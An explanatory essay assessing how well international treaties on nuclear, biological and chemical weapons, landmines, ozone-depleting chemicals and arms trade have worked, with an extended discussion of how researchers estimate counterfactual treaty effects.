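# How effective are international treaties at regulating dangerous technologies?

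## What do treaties on dangerous technologies require?

International treaties on dangerous technologies require states to accept limits on weapons, chemicals or trades that can do large-scale harm. The best-known treaties cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Others cover landmines, exports of conventional arms and the industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A related UN protocol covers trafficking in persons, which is a crime rather than a technology, but states try to suppress it by some of the same means. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also banned possession of biological weapons. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the United Nations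 Office for Disarmament Affairs.

The harms these treaties target all persist in some form. Landmines still kill people, North Korea has built nuclear weapons, and factories have secretly made banned ozone-destroying gases. How much the treaties have achieved is therefore open to dispute. Assessing them starts with what states agree to do, which is sometimes much less than a treaty's title suggests.

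### Joining and leaving

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules for treaties. Its basic principle is consent, so a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not agreed to it. Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith and may not use their own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

No world government can impose a ban on a state that refuses it, and the International Court of Justice hears a dispute only when the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but each of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France) holds a veto. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025) draws on 21 interviews with negotiators and other specialists and concludes that states make arms control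 treaties mainly to improve their own relative position. Trust between them helps but is not essential. Bennett chose the study's ten treaties partly for their high compliance and reduction of harm, so the findings tell us more about how successful treaties come about than about how often attempts succeed.

Once negotiators have settled a text, states sign it. For most large treaties, a signature does not yet bind the state to the terms, but it signals willingness to continue and, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains, obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the binding step, and the time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win domestic approval and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can usually accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification.

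Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria signed the Biological Weapons Convention before it took effect in 1975 but have still not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have neither signed nor acceded. Cost is very unlikely to be the obstacle, since UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) lists estimated contributions of $21 for Djibouti and just under $12,000 for Israel.

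Each treaty sets out which states, or how many, must ratify it before it enters into force and becomes binding on those that have ratified. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) required ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states, a threshold it met in two years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force.

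Treaties on the most dangerous weapons let states withdraw at short notice. Article X of the NPT, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, lets a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must give three months' notice and name the events. The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly the same clause, and so does the Chemical Weapons Convention, with 90 days' notice (*Duration and Withdrawal*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Each state judges its own reasons, but others may dispute the withdrawal. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how an agreement on AI might end, that the UN does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate. Finke also cites a survey of 86 international agreements in which a four-month notice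 period would fall at the 28th percentile, so three months is less notice than most of those agreements require.

Under the Vienna Convention, states may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state leaving on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice.

### The main agreements

| Agreement (year agreed; in force) | Members | What it forbids or requires | Who inspects | What follows a breach | How a state leaves |
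|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968; 1970) | 191 | Five nuclear powers may not pass on nuclear weapons; all other members may not acquire them; all must negotiate on disarmament | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in the non-nuclear states | Report to the Security Council, which may impose sanctions | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972; 1975) | 189 | No developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring of biological weapons | Nobody; members exchange yearly reports | Complaint to the Security Council, which may investigate | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events |
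| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993; 1997) | 193 | No making, holding or using of chemical weapons; members must destroy their stocks | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Loss of membership rights, collective measures, referral to the UN | 90 days' notice, citing extraordinary events |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997; 1999) | About 160 | No using, making, stockpiling or transferring of anti-personnel mines; members must destroy stocks and clear mined land | No standing inspectorate; yearly reports, and members may send a fact-finding mission | Requests for explanation; no fixed penalty | Six months' notice; no effect until any war the state is fighting ends |
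| Montreal Protocol (1987; 1989) | 198 | Members must cut production and consumption of listed ozone-destroying chemicals on a schedule | Nobody; members report yearly data | Assistance, then warnings, then suspension of rights | One year's notice, after an initial four years |
| Arms Trade Treaty (2013; 2014) | Over 115 | No arms transfers that a state knows would serve genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes | Nobody; members file yearly reports | Consultation between states; no fixed penalty | 90 days' notice |
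| UN protocol against trafficking in persons (2000; 2003) | Over 180 | Members must make trafficking a crime | Nobody; members review one another's laws | Negotiation, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice, with an opt-out | One year's notice |

The treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines are total bans that apply equally to every member. Even a total ban can be hard to apply to dual-use technology, which serves both peaceful and harmful purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than listing forbidden germs. The same flask may therefore be lawful in a vaccine laboratory and unlawful in a weapons programme, so an inspector would have to judge its purpose as well as its contents.

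The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) describes a treaty without an implementing organisation. The Unit, which handles the paperwork, has an approved staff of four. Members agreed in 1986 to send one another yearly reports on their laboratories, disease outbreaks and defence research, and the most they have submitted in a year so far is 113. Since 2023, a working group open to all members has been discussing verification, or how parties check on one another. It decides by consensus, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The group's last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026.

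The Chemical Weapons Convention is one of the more demanding treaties. The OPCW's *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons* reports 193 member states. Each must submit declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. OPCW inspectors routinely visit relevant plants, and any member can request a short-notice inspection of a suspect site in another.

The NPT divides its members into two classes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member gives up the right to nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs. In return, these members get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise in Article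 VI that all parties will negotiate in good faith on disarmament, though the article sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

Members of the NPT still dispute whether each side is keeping its half of the bargain. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the treaty's latest five-yearly conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The American delegate called Iran a "prolific Treaty violator", and Iran's delegate accused the United States, Britain and France of violating their own duty to disarm. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the treaty's legal obligations still apply.

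The Montreal Protocol requires members to phase out production and consumption of the listed chemicals step by step, and gives poorer countries more time. Under the trafficking protocol, members promise to pass and apply criminal laws against people who traffic others, because governments are not the main offenders. The Arms Trade Treaty is the hardest to classify. It leaves the arms trade legal but obliges each government to refuse certain deals, so its effect depends almost entirely on national export licensing.

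### How a treaty could change behaviour

A treaty has an effect only if it changes what some government, company or person does, and it could do this in several ways.

One requirement is information about what other parties are doing. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is arming may arm as a precaution, and the rival may then do the same. Declarations and inspections can break that cycle by showing each side that the other is not arming. They can also reveal cheating early enough for others to respond.

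The oldest way to secure compliance is reciprocity, in which each state holds back as long as the others do. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-state treaty commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. In a treaty with many members, any other member may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as it would under many disarmament treaties. The Convention does not allow these responses for provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. Reciprocity also does little to prevent trafficking, since no government gains anything by tolerating traffickers at home just because its neighbour does.

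Most people use "enforcement" to mean the penalties that others impose on a state for breaking an agreement, such as sanctions, trade restrictions or force. Treaty bodies control few of these. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* explains that the IAEA detects and reports, while any enforcement is up to states and the Security Council. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the UN (*Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). Members took away Syria's rights at the OPCW in 2021, after findings that its forces had repeatedly used poison gas, and restored its vote in 2026, after the fall of the Assad regime. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*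 (2026) calls the measure "largely symbolic".

Supply controls do not need the target's cooperation, because they bind its suppliers. A treaty can therefore use them to restrict even states that have not consented to it. Under Article III of the NPT, no member may provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material. A government that wants a bomb, whether or not it has joined the treaty, then has to build the equipment itself or find a supplier willing to break the rule.

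Domestic law applies a treaty's obligations to companies and individuals. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to take the national measures needed to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. Once a parliament has passed a law to do this, police and customs officers can enforce it without consulting an international body. The UN Security Council extended this approach in 2004 with resolution 1540, which requires all states, including those outside the weapons treaties, to make it illegal for private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

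Last, a ban may stigmatize a weapon so strongly that leaders avoid it even when it would be useful and nobody could punish them. Bennett gives campaigning groups much of the credit for building such taboos outside the nuclear field, but admits it is hard to tell whether a treaty created a norm or recorded an existing one. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to keep an AI agreement if they have no physical means of stopping one another.

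### Compliance and effectiveness

Whether any of these routes works in practice is a separate matter from whether states obey. On a mountain road with so many bends that nobody can drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour, a speed limit of 80 changes nothing, even though every driver obeys it. If a limit of 30 outside the village school slows most cars from 50 to 35, the children are safer even though most drivers are breaking the law.

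Compliance is behaviour that matches what a treaty requires, whatever the reason for it. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour or harm that the treaty causes, compared with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so every claim about effectiveness rests on an estimate, even when it looks like a simple count. The NTI paper suggests that one might ultimately measure the non-proliferation regime by the number of states that have acquired nuclear weapons since it began, but that number means little without an estimate of how many would have acquired them otherwise. Similarly, CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in keeping germ weapons from spreading as widely as many had feared, but their limited spread alone does not show that the convention contributed to it.

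Collective capacity is the ability of states acting together to change how a technology's harms develop, which is broader than the success of any one treaty. If American promises to defend allies and informal agreements among suppliers did more than the NPT to keep countries from building the bomb, the treaty would deserve less credit, but states would still have shown that together they could slow the spread of a weapon.

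## Does continuing harm show that a treaty has failed?

The pessimistic argument about treaties on dangerous technologies has two premises and two conclusions:

1. States have agreed treaties to regulate these technologies.
2. The harms continue.
3. So the treaties do not work.
4. So humanity cannot govern dangerous technologies.

A treaty covers only some of the harm that a technology causes. India, Pakistan and Israel built their nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a mine buried in 1985 can kill a farmer today even if nobody has laid another since. Such harm may reveal serious gaps in a treaty's coverage, but it does not show that the treaty's rules had no effect on the states that accepted them.

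The second premise, that the harms continue, is true but weak, because it would be true whether the harms had doubled or fallen by 99%.

People who say that a treaty has failed may mean that the harm still exists, that the treaty had no effect on it, or that states cannot control it even by acting together. Continuing harm establishes only the first of these. Showing that the treaty had no effect requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. Showing that states cannot control the harm together requires still more evidence, because a different treaty, or something other than a treaty, might have worked.

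### From continuing harm to a useless treaty

In a 2014 Opinio Juris blog post, *Ukraine, International Law, and the Perfect Compliance Fallacy*, the law professor Peter Spiro named this faulty inference. Russian forces had just entered Ukraine, and Spiro accused sceptics of treating one unpunished breach as proof that international law is an illusion, although no legal system achieves perfect compliance. Posner, his main target, rejected the charge in *Ukraine and The Limits of International Law* and agreed that nobody can infer anything from a single case. Posner argued that one has to ask what countries would have done if the UN system had never existed, and whether Russia would then have invaded Armenia as well. Pointing out that countries sometimes break the law, or sometimes keep it, is not enough. Spiro and Posner therefore agree on how to find out what international law achieves,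 though they disagree about how much that is.

A rule can work even when people constantly break it. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of Los Angeles, which has never met the smog limits under the US Clean Air Act. In the late 1980s the city could exceed the ozone limit on 180 days in a year, but by 1999 the estimate was under 60. Raustiala acknowledges that other causes may have contributed, but few people would say that the law had no effect.

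Montana provided something closer to an experiment in the 1990s, when it dropped its daytime speed limit and asked drivers only to be reasonable. The share of drivers going over 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months. Most people drove much as before, which suggests that habit and road conditions had mostly kept speeds down, but the old limit had evidently restrained a few. Even this small effect may be overstated, since most of the very fast drivers came from other states and some may have gone to Montana because they could speed there.

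### Forty states and a weapon

A treaty can do a great deal and still look like a failure. Suppose that forty states could build a certain weapon, and that without a treaty each has a 5% chance of starting to build it in any given year. The chance that a given state holds off for thirty years is 0.95^30, or about 21%, so about 31 of the forty would have started by then.

If a treaty cuts the yearly chance to 1%, each state has a 74% chance of holding off for thirty years, and only about 10 will have tried. Observers see those 10 violations, but the treaty has also prevented 21 attempts, about two-thirds of the number expected without it (researchers would call this an effectiveness score of about 0.67).

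Each of the ten attempts is documented by a date, satellite photographs and an emergency meeting of the Security Council, but the 21 attempts that the treaty prevented left no such evidence. Thirty states never tried, and about nine of them would have held off without the treaty. Outside observers cannot tell those nine from the other 21. Even the leaders of the 21 may not know that the treaty made a difference, if it kept the idea from ever being raised in cabinet.

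Restraint in developing weapons is easy to overlook. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes the deterrent effect of nuclear inspections as "silent evidence" because it consists of things governments did not do. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas on whether states could hold back AI, argues that people remember new weapons and broken agreements but pay little attention to weapons nobody built. One such weapon was a bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, with 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

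*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) found that the same problem distorts the record of American sanctions. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, they have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes that were already under way. Miller argues that they worked earlier, by deterring leaders who depended on American trade or protection from starting a programme. Only insulated, inward-looking regimes went ahead, so the United States ended up imposing sanctions on the governments least likely to give in to them. The policy therefore looks useless if it is judged only by how many programmes it ended. Miller supports the argument with a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. Researchers can't observe a deterred programme directly, but they can check whether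 the states with most to lose started fewer programmes.

Violations can also go undetected. Iraq made significant progress towards a nuclear weapon in secret while it was a member of the NPT and subject to inspections, which came to light in 1991, after the Gulf War. A short list of known violations may therefore mean that states are complying, or that inspectors are missing violations.

### When nothing happens

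Crediting a treaty with every disaster that did not occur is just as mistaken. In the forty-state example, the yearly chance might have been 1% even without the treaty, perhaps because the weapon was expensive and not very useful. The treaty would then have prevented nothing, and observers would have seen the same ten violations.

| | Yearly chance per state without the treaty | Yearly chance with it | Attempts in 30 years without it | Attempts with it | Attempts prevented |
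|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty works | 5% | 1% | 31 | 10 | 21 |
| The treaty does nothing | 1% | 1% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Both cases have thirty states without the weapon, but concluding from this that the treaty worked would be right in one case and wrong in the other. Counting violations can't show whether the treaty worked either. That depends on the figure of 31, which is an estimate of what would have happened without the treaty.

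States can comply almost perfectly with a treaty that has little effect. Raustiala writes that for most of their history, the international whaling agreements set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch anyway. Compliance looked nearly perfect, but the agreements had almost no effect on whaling. Even the compliance was partly fake, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states met many of their environmental obligations because their factories had closed. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, gives a related example from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. By the time Russia ratified it, the country's emissions had already fallen greatly for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

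The NPT's good record may also be partly due to which states joined it. Most members were not trying to build nuclear weapons when they joined, and some scholars think the treaty does little more than separate the states that don't want these weapons from those that do.

When a catastrophe is rare, its absence is especially poor evidence that a treaty works. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year without an effective treaty and a 0.5% chance with one. The chance of fifty years without a catastrophe is then 61% if the treaty doesn't work and 78% if it does. After those fifty years, someone who initially gave the treaty even odds of working should raise their estimate only from 50% to 56%.

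### When one failure is enough

Preventing two-thirds of attempts is a good result if each attempt does limited damage, but it offers little reassurance if a single attempt is enough for disaster. This is a stronger argument for pessimism than the fact that violations occur. If each of forty states still has a 1% chance per year of making an attempt under the treaty, the probability that none of them does so in thirty years is about six in a million. For a 90% chance of no attempts over that period, the treaty would have to reduce each state's yearly chance to below 0.01%, more than a hundred times lower.

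The same arithmetic applies to a single global risk. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is about 63%. A treaty that halved the yearly risk would still leave a chance of about 39%. To reduce the chance over the century to 1%, the yearly risk would have to fall to about one in ten thousand. These figures assume that the risk is constant and that one year does not affect the next. Neither assumption is realistic, but no plausible adjustment makes a modest yearly risk safe to run indefinitely.

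The right standard for judging a treaty depends on the kind of harm it addresses. Some harms are cumulative, such as mine injuries, trafficking and the release of ozone-destroying gases. A death from a mine is irreversible, but people can still prevent the next one. For harms like these, the sensible measure is how much of the harm a treaty prevents, and at what cost. A treaty that prevents two-thirds of mine casualties is two-thirds effective, and its members can keep working to prevent the rest.

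Other harms, such as a large nuclear war or possibly a pandemic from an engineered germ, would be irreversible for everyone at once. A treaty against these should be judged by the chance that the world gets through the whole dangerous period without one. The benefit of halving the yearly risk then depends on how long the period lasts. If a vaccine that could stop any engineered germ were twenty years away, halving a 1% yearly risk would lower the danger over the whole period from 18% to just under 10%. If no such protection is coming, halving the risk mainly provides more time, since the chance of catastrophe then reaches 63% after two centuries instead of one.

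That time is still very valuable. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, lowering its probability over the century from 63% to 39% saves 240 million lives in expectation, far more than any treaty on landmines could save. The pessimist can fairly say that such a treaty leaves far too much risk, but that doesn't show that the treaty did nothing.

A treaty can also prevent disaster despite some violations if it reveals them early and there are many steps between the violation and the disaster. A state that starts a weapons programme may need years to finish it, which gives other states time to respond. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and the IAEA then checked that it was keeping its commitment, as CSIS notes. When there are few steps, as there might be with a germ that one laboratory could make and release, even one or two violations could lead to disaster.

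The harder problem for the optimist is which states remain undeterred. Erik Voeten, a political scientist quoted by Opinio Juris, argued that people would question a domestic legal system in which a few powerful actors could "confidently and predictably" ignore the rules. Spiro conceded part of this, but replied that it happens at home too. The US Congress and presidents kept using the legislative veto, by which Congress overrules an official's decision without passing a law, after the Supreme Court had declared it unconstitutional. This is a fair defence of calling international law "law", but it offers no reassurance about dangerous weapons, because powerful states can do the most damage. Miller's findings point to a similar worry about isolated regimes, which were the ones that sanctions failed to deter. If a treaty deters the 21 states that frightened people least, counting attempts will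 exaggerate how much safer it has made the world.

### Weak design, lack of will or incapacity

Even if a treaty has failed by whichever standard suits the harm, that does not show that humanity cannot govern the technology. The rules may have been badly designed, governments may not have wanted to make them work, or the task may have been too hard for them.

The best evidence that a treaty's design was at fault would come from the same states dealing with the same harm under a different rule. Oil tankers provide almost exactly that comparison. Tankers used to fill some of their empty cargo tanks with seawater for ballast, wash out the others, and dump the oily mixture into the sea. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the total at a million or more tonnes of oil a year. The international convention on pollution from ships both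 limited how much oil a captain could discharge, for example to 60 litres per mile in the open sea, and required owners to fit equipment that kept oil and ballast water apart or cleaned the tanks with crude oil.

*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) found much higher compliance with the rule requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks than with the limits on discharges at sea. Both rules covered the same countries over the same period, and both gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat. Separate tanks cost about $5 million per ship and added $1,500 to each voyage, and most shipping states objected to the expense. But an inspector in any port could see whether a tanker had the right tanks and could detain it if it did not. To enforce the discharge limits, a patrol aircraft had to catch a captain exceeding them on the open sea, and then the country where the ship was registered had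 to prosecute. The high compliance with the tank rule is also good evidence that the rule changed what owners did, because the tanks brought them no economic benefit. Anyone who had looked only at the discharge limits might have concluded that states could not control pollution on the high seas.

Inspections under the NPT also had a design flaw before 1991. The IAEA concentrated on material that governments declared, and Iraq did its secret work elsewhere. The agency's board then affirmed that inspectors should also look for undeclared material, and in 1997 it approved a new agreement giving them more power to do so. The fix was imperfect, since the IAEA later largely missed a reactor in Syria, but it shows that a failure can come from a rule that states can change.

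Showing that governments lacked the will to act requires different evidence: a remedy that they could afford, had good reason to think would work, and rejected. The Biological Weapons Convention may be an example, since it lacks the inspectors that the Chemical Weapons Convention has. But so much biological work has both peaceful and military uses that inspectors might not be able to detect violations. Trial inspections could help show whether they can. If inspectors with full access could reliably tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory, the lack of inspections would suggest a lack of will rather than a real limit on what states can verify.

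Sometimes there is no practical difference between states being unwilling to cooperate and being unable to. Posner argues that cooperation between states lasts only if each of them does better by keeping to the deal than by breaking it. On this view, international law works well for coordination and for bargains between two countries, but much less well for problems where every state would like the others to make the sacrifices. If any government in the same position would refuse to make them, it doesn't help much to say that states could have succeeded had they wanted to.

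To show that treaties cannot control dangerous technologies, one would need to see well-designed treaties fail repeatedly, even with the backing of governments that accepted real sacrifices. Studies that measure treaties' effects are much better evidence than continuing harm, and they give pessimists some support. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* describes a synthesis led by Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law, that covered 224 quantitative evaluations. Only treaties on trade and finance were associated with progress towards their goals. But treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better than those without, which suggests that weak design explains some of the poor results. The synthesis also covers only the treaties that states chose to write, many of which were weak from the start.

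One clear success would refute the claim that humanity cannot govern dangerous technologies. Verfassungsblog lists many possible successes. For instance, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for weapons that would have spread radioactive dust, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. But in many of the listed cases, governments gave up a technology on their own, after it proved expensive or rival departments fought over it. Those cases show that states don't have to build everything they can imagine, but not that they can restrain one another.

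It is harder to refute the narrower claim that states cannot jointly give up a technology that promises a large military advantage and is easy to hide. Giving up a weapon that generals did not much want proves little about the claim. Testing it requires cases in which governments wanted the weapon, could have built it, and held back because others agreed to do the same.

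## What evidence would tell a useless treaty from a partly effective one?

In the forty-state example, a useless treaty and one that prevented two-thirds of all attempts left the same ten violations. Telling them apart takes evidence about what states would have done without the treaty. Some of the most explicit attempts to estimate this are about air pollution, partly because governments publish emissions figures every year but no figures on secret weapons programmes.

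### Scoring a treaty

*Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Helm and Sprinz, 2000) places a treaty's results on a scale between two hypothetical outcomes. The bottom is the outcome with no regime (NR); "regime" is the field's word for a treaty together with its institutions. The top is the collective optimum (CO), which is what states would do if they acted as one and counted the damage they cause abroad as well as at home. Actual performance (AP) usually falls in between.

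The improvement due to the treaty is AP − NR, and the most that any treaty could have added is CO − NR. The effectiveness score is the first as a share of the second:

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

If countries would have cut pollution by 20% without the treaty, a perfect treaty would have produced a 60% cut, and the actual cut was 30%, the score is 10/40, or 0.25. A treaty that changed nothing scores 0. The formula omits the treaty's own targets because states may have agreed only to targets they expected to meet anyway.

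Helm and Sprinz tested the score on acid rain in Europe. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides drift across borders and damage lakes and forests, so each country suffers from its neighbours' power stations. A 1979 convention set up a framework for dealing with it. Under the convention's Helsinki Protocol of 1985, members had to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required members to bring nitrogen oxide emissions back to 1987 levels by the end of 1994.

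To estimate what would have happened without the convention, research teams in ten countries interviewed senior experts from government, environmental groups and universities. They asked each expert by what percentage their government would have cut sulphur on its own over the period, given the economic and political changes that took place. A long-standing specialist on the convention answered the same question for every country, and Helm and Sprinz averaged the two estimates. For nitrogen oxides, they had only the specialist's answers.

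They then worked out the optimum from the same answers. A country acting alone should cut emissions until removing one more tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne does at home. In the optimum, it should continue until the cost equals the damage done everywhere:

- No treaty: MCᵢ = tᵢᵢ × dᵢ
- Optimum: MCᵢ = Σⱼ (tᵢⱼ × dⱼ)

MCᵢ is country i's cost of removing one more tonne, tᵢⱼ is the share of its emissions that lands in country j, and dⱼ is the harm from one more tonne landing in country j, as that country's government sees it. If a tonne does €100 of damage at home and €300 abroad, a government acting alone will pay up to €100 to remove it, but at the optimum it would pay up to €400. Helm and Sprinz inferred how much each government cared about damage at home from the experts' estimate of what it would have done alone and from data on cleanup costs. They combined this with data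 on where each country's pollution lands to calculate the optimum for all countries at once.

| Cuts in emissions | Without the treaty (NR) | Actual (AP) | Optimum (CO) | Score | Score with linear damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide, 1980–1993 | 41% | 49% | 62% | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 1987–1994 | 11% | 14% | 21% | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The experts thought Europe as a whole would have cut sulphur by 41% anyway, well over the 30% the protocol required. Meeting the target was therefore weak evidence that the protocol worked. They still credited the convention with another 8 percentage points. The estimated effect varied widely between countries. Hungary cut its emissions by 54% instead of the 32% expected without the convention. Britain, which never signed the Helsinki Protocol, cut its emissions by 35% instead of 29%, so the convention may have influenced even states that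 refused its strictest rules.

The last column of the table gives the scores if damage rises in proportion to pollution. In the main version, damage rises with the square of the pollution above what nature can absorb. Nobody had good data on which assumption is right. The nitrogen result is also fragile because the whole estimated effect is 3 percentage points and depends on one person's judgement, so a small error could account for all of it.

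### Can anyone know the two ends of the scale?

Oran Young, a leading scholar of environmental treaties, objected that neither end of the scale can be known well. *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) summarises the objections and replies to them. At the lower end, Young argued that Helm and Sprinz's model exaggerates a treaty's contribution by assuming that countries without one would not coordinate at all. The model also leaves out population, economic growth and new technology, and some models of this kind predict several possible outcomes instead of one. At the upper end, people disagree about what counts as optimal. An economist may want the lowest total cost, while an ecologist may want pollution kept below the level at which lakes die. A treaty might also score well on pollution while its side effects did more harm than good.

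Hovi and colleagues replied that the experts knew how much countries had been cooperating before the treaty and could allow for it, so the estimates did not assume a world without coordination. They agreed that no model can include every cause, but pointed out that this is true of every theory in political science. They also argued that rough estimates can still support comparisons. If a researcher makes about the same error in scoring a treaty before and after its rules change, the scores should still show whether the treaty became more or less effective.

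Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, rejected the argument that a faulty measure is better than none. Hovi and colleagues replied in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003) that their measure was imperfect but not fundamentally flawed. They added that most of the alternatives can show only whether a treaty made a difference, not how much of the problem remains.

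To tell a useless treaty from a partly effective one, it is enough to know whether states did better than they would have done without it. If they did, the score is above zero wherever the optimum lies. Young's doubts about the optimum matter more for ranking treaties, since changing the assumed damage curve moved the sulphur score from 0.39 to 0.24. His doubts about the no-treaty outcome are harder to avoid, because every method has to estimate that outcome. Young did not conclude from them that treaties have no effect. In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, a later comparison of two large research projects, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young agreed that regimes clearly make a difference.

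The score also leaves out time. A treaty that cuts pollution to a given level after five years gets the same score as one that takes fifteen, although the slower one allows ten more years of damage. *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness* (Grundig 2012) proposes measuring effects over the whole life of a treaty and also counting what the world lost while states were negotiating.

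### Estimating what would have happened

Researchers can also use data instead of expert opinion to estimate what would have happened without a treaty. The simplest way is to compare the harm before the treaty with the harm after it. That comparison would credit the acid rain convention with the whole 49% fall in sulphur, although the experts expected most of that fall even without the convention. In an earlier version of their paper, Helm and Sprinz (1999) warned that economic collapse in eastern Europe might in principle explain virtually all of the fall in that region.

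A matched comparison pairs each treaty member with a non-member that had similar wealth, industry and past emissions. Events that affect everyone, such as a change in the oil price, affect both countries, so researchers are less likely to mistake their effects for the treaty's. But a government that worries about its forests may both join the treaty and cut pollution, and a researcher who has no measure of that worry will attribute the cuts to the treaty. This selection effect can make a useless treaty look effective.

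Difference in differences compares the change in members' emissions with the change in non-members' emissions. If members' emissions fall from 100 to 60 while non-members' fall from 80 to 60, members have cut 40 and non-members 20, so the estimated effect of the treaty is a cut of 20. Comparing changes removes the effect of any permanent difference between the two groups. But the method assumes that both groups' emissions would have changed by the same amount without the treaty, which is false if members were already cutting theirs faster.

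Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) used this design in *Do collective actions clear common air?*, with data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They gave each country its own curved trend to allow for countries already being on different paths. They found no significant effect of the Helsinki Protocol or the 1994 protocol that replaced it.

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, argues that those trends absorbed most of the effect. If a treaty makes emissions fall steadily for many years, a curve fitted to the whole period will include most of that fall, and the treaty will seem to have done little. Isaksen used synthetic control, which compares each member with a weighted mix of non-members. Norway might be compared with a mix of 60% New Zealand and 40% Japan, for example, if that mix had followed Norway's emissions closely before the treaty. The gap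 that opens between Norway and the mix afterwards is the estimated effect. To see whether chance could produce such gaps, Isaksen also built mixes for countries that had not joined, and compared the sizes of the gaps.

After ten years, members' emissions were lower than their twins' by 22% for sulphur, 18% for nitrogen oxides and 20% for volatile organic compounds, which a third protocol covers. Helm and Sprinz's figures imply smaller effects. Cutting sulphur emissions by 49% instead of 41% leaves them about 14% lower than they would have been, and the same calculation for nitrogen oxides gives only about 3%. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Isaksen looked at countries that had ratified each protocol and left out those most disrupted by the Soviet collapse.

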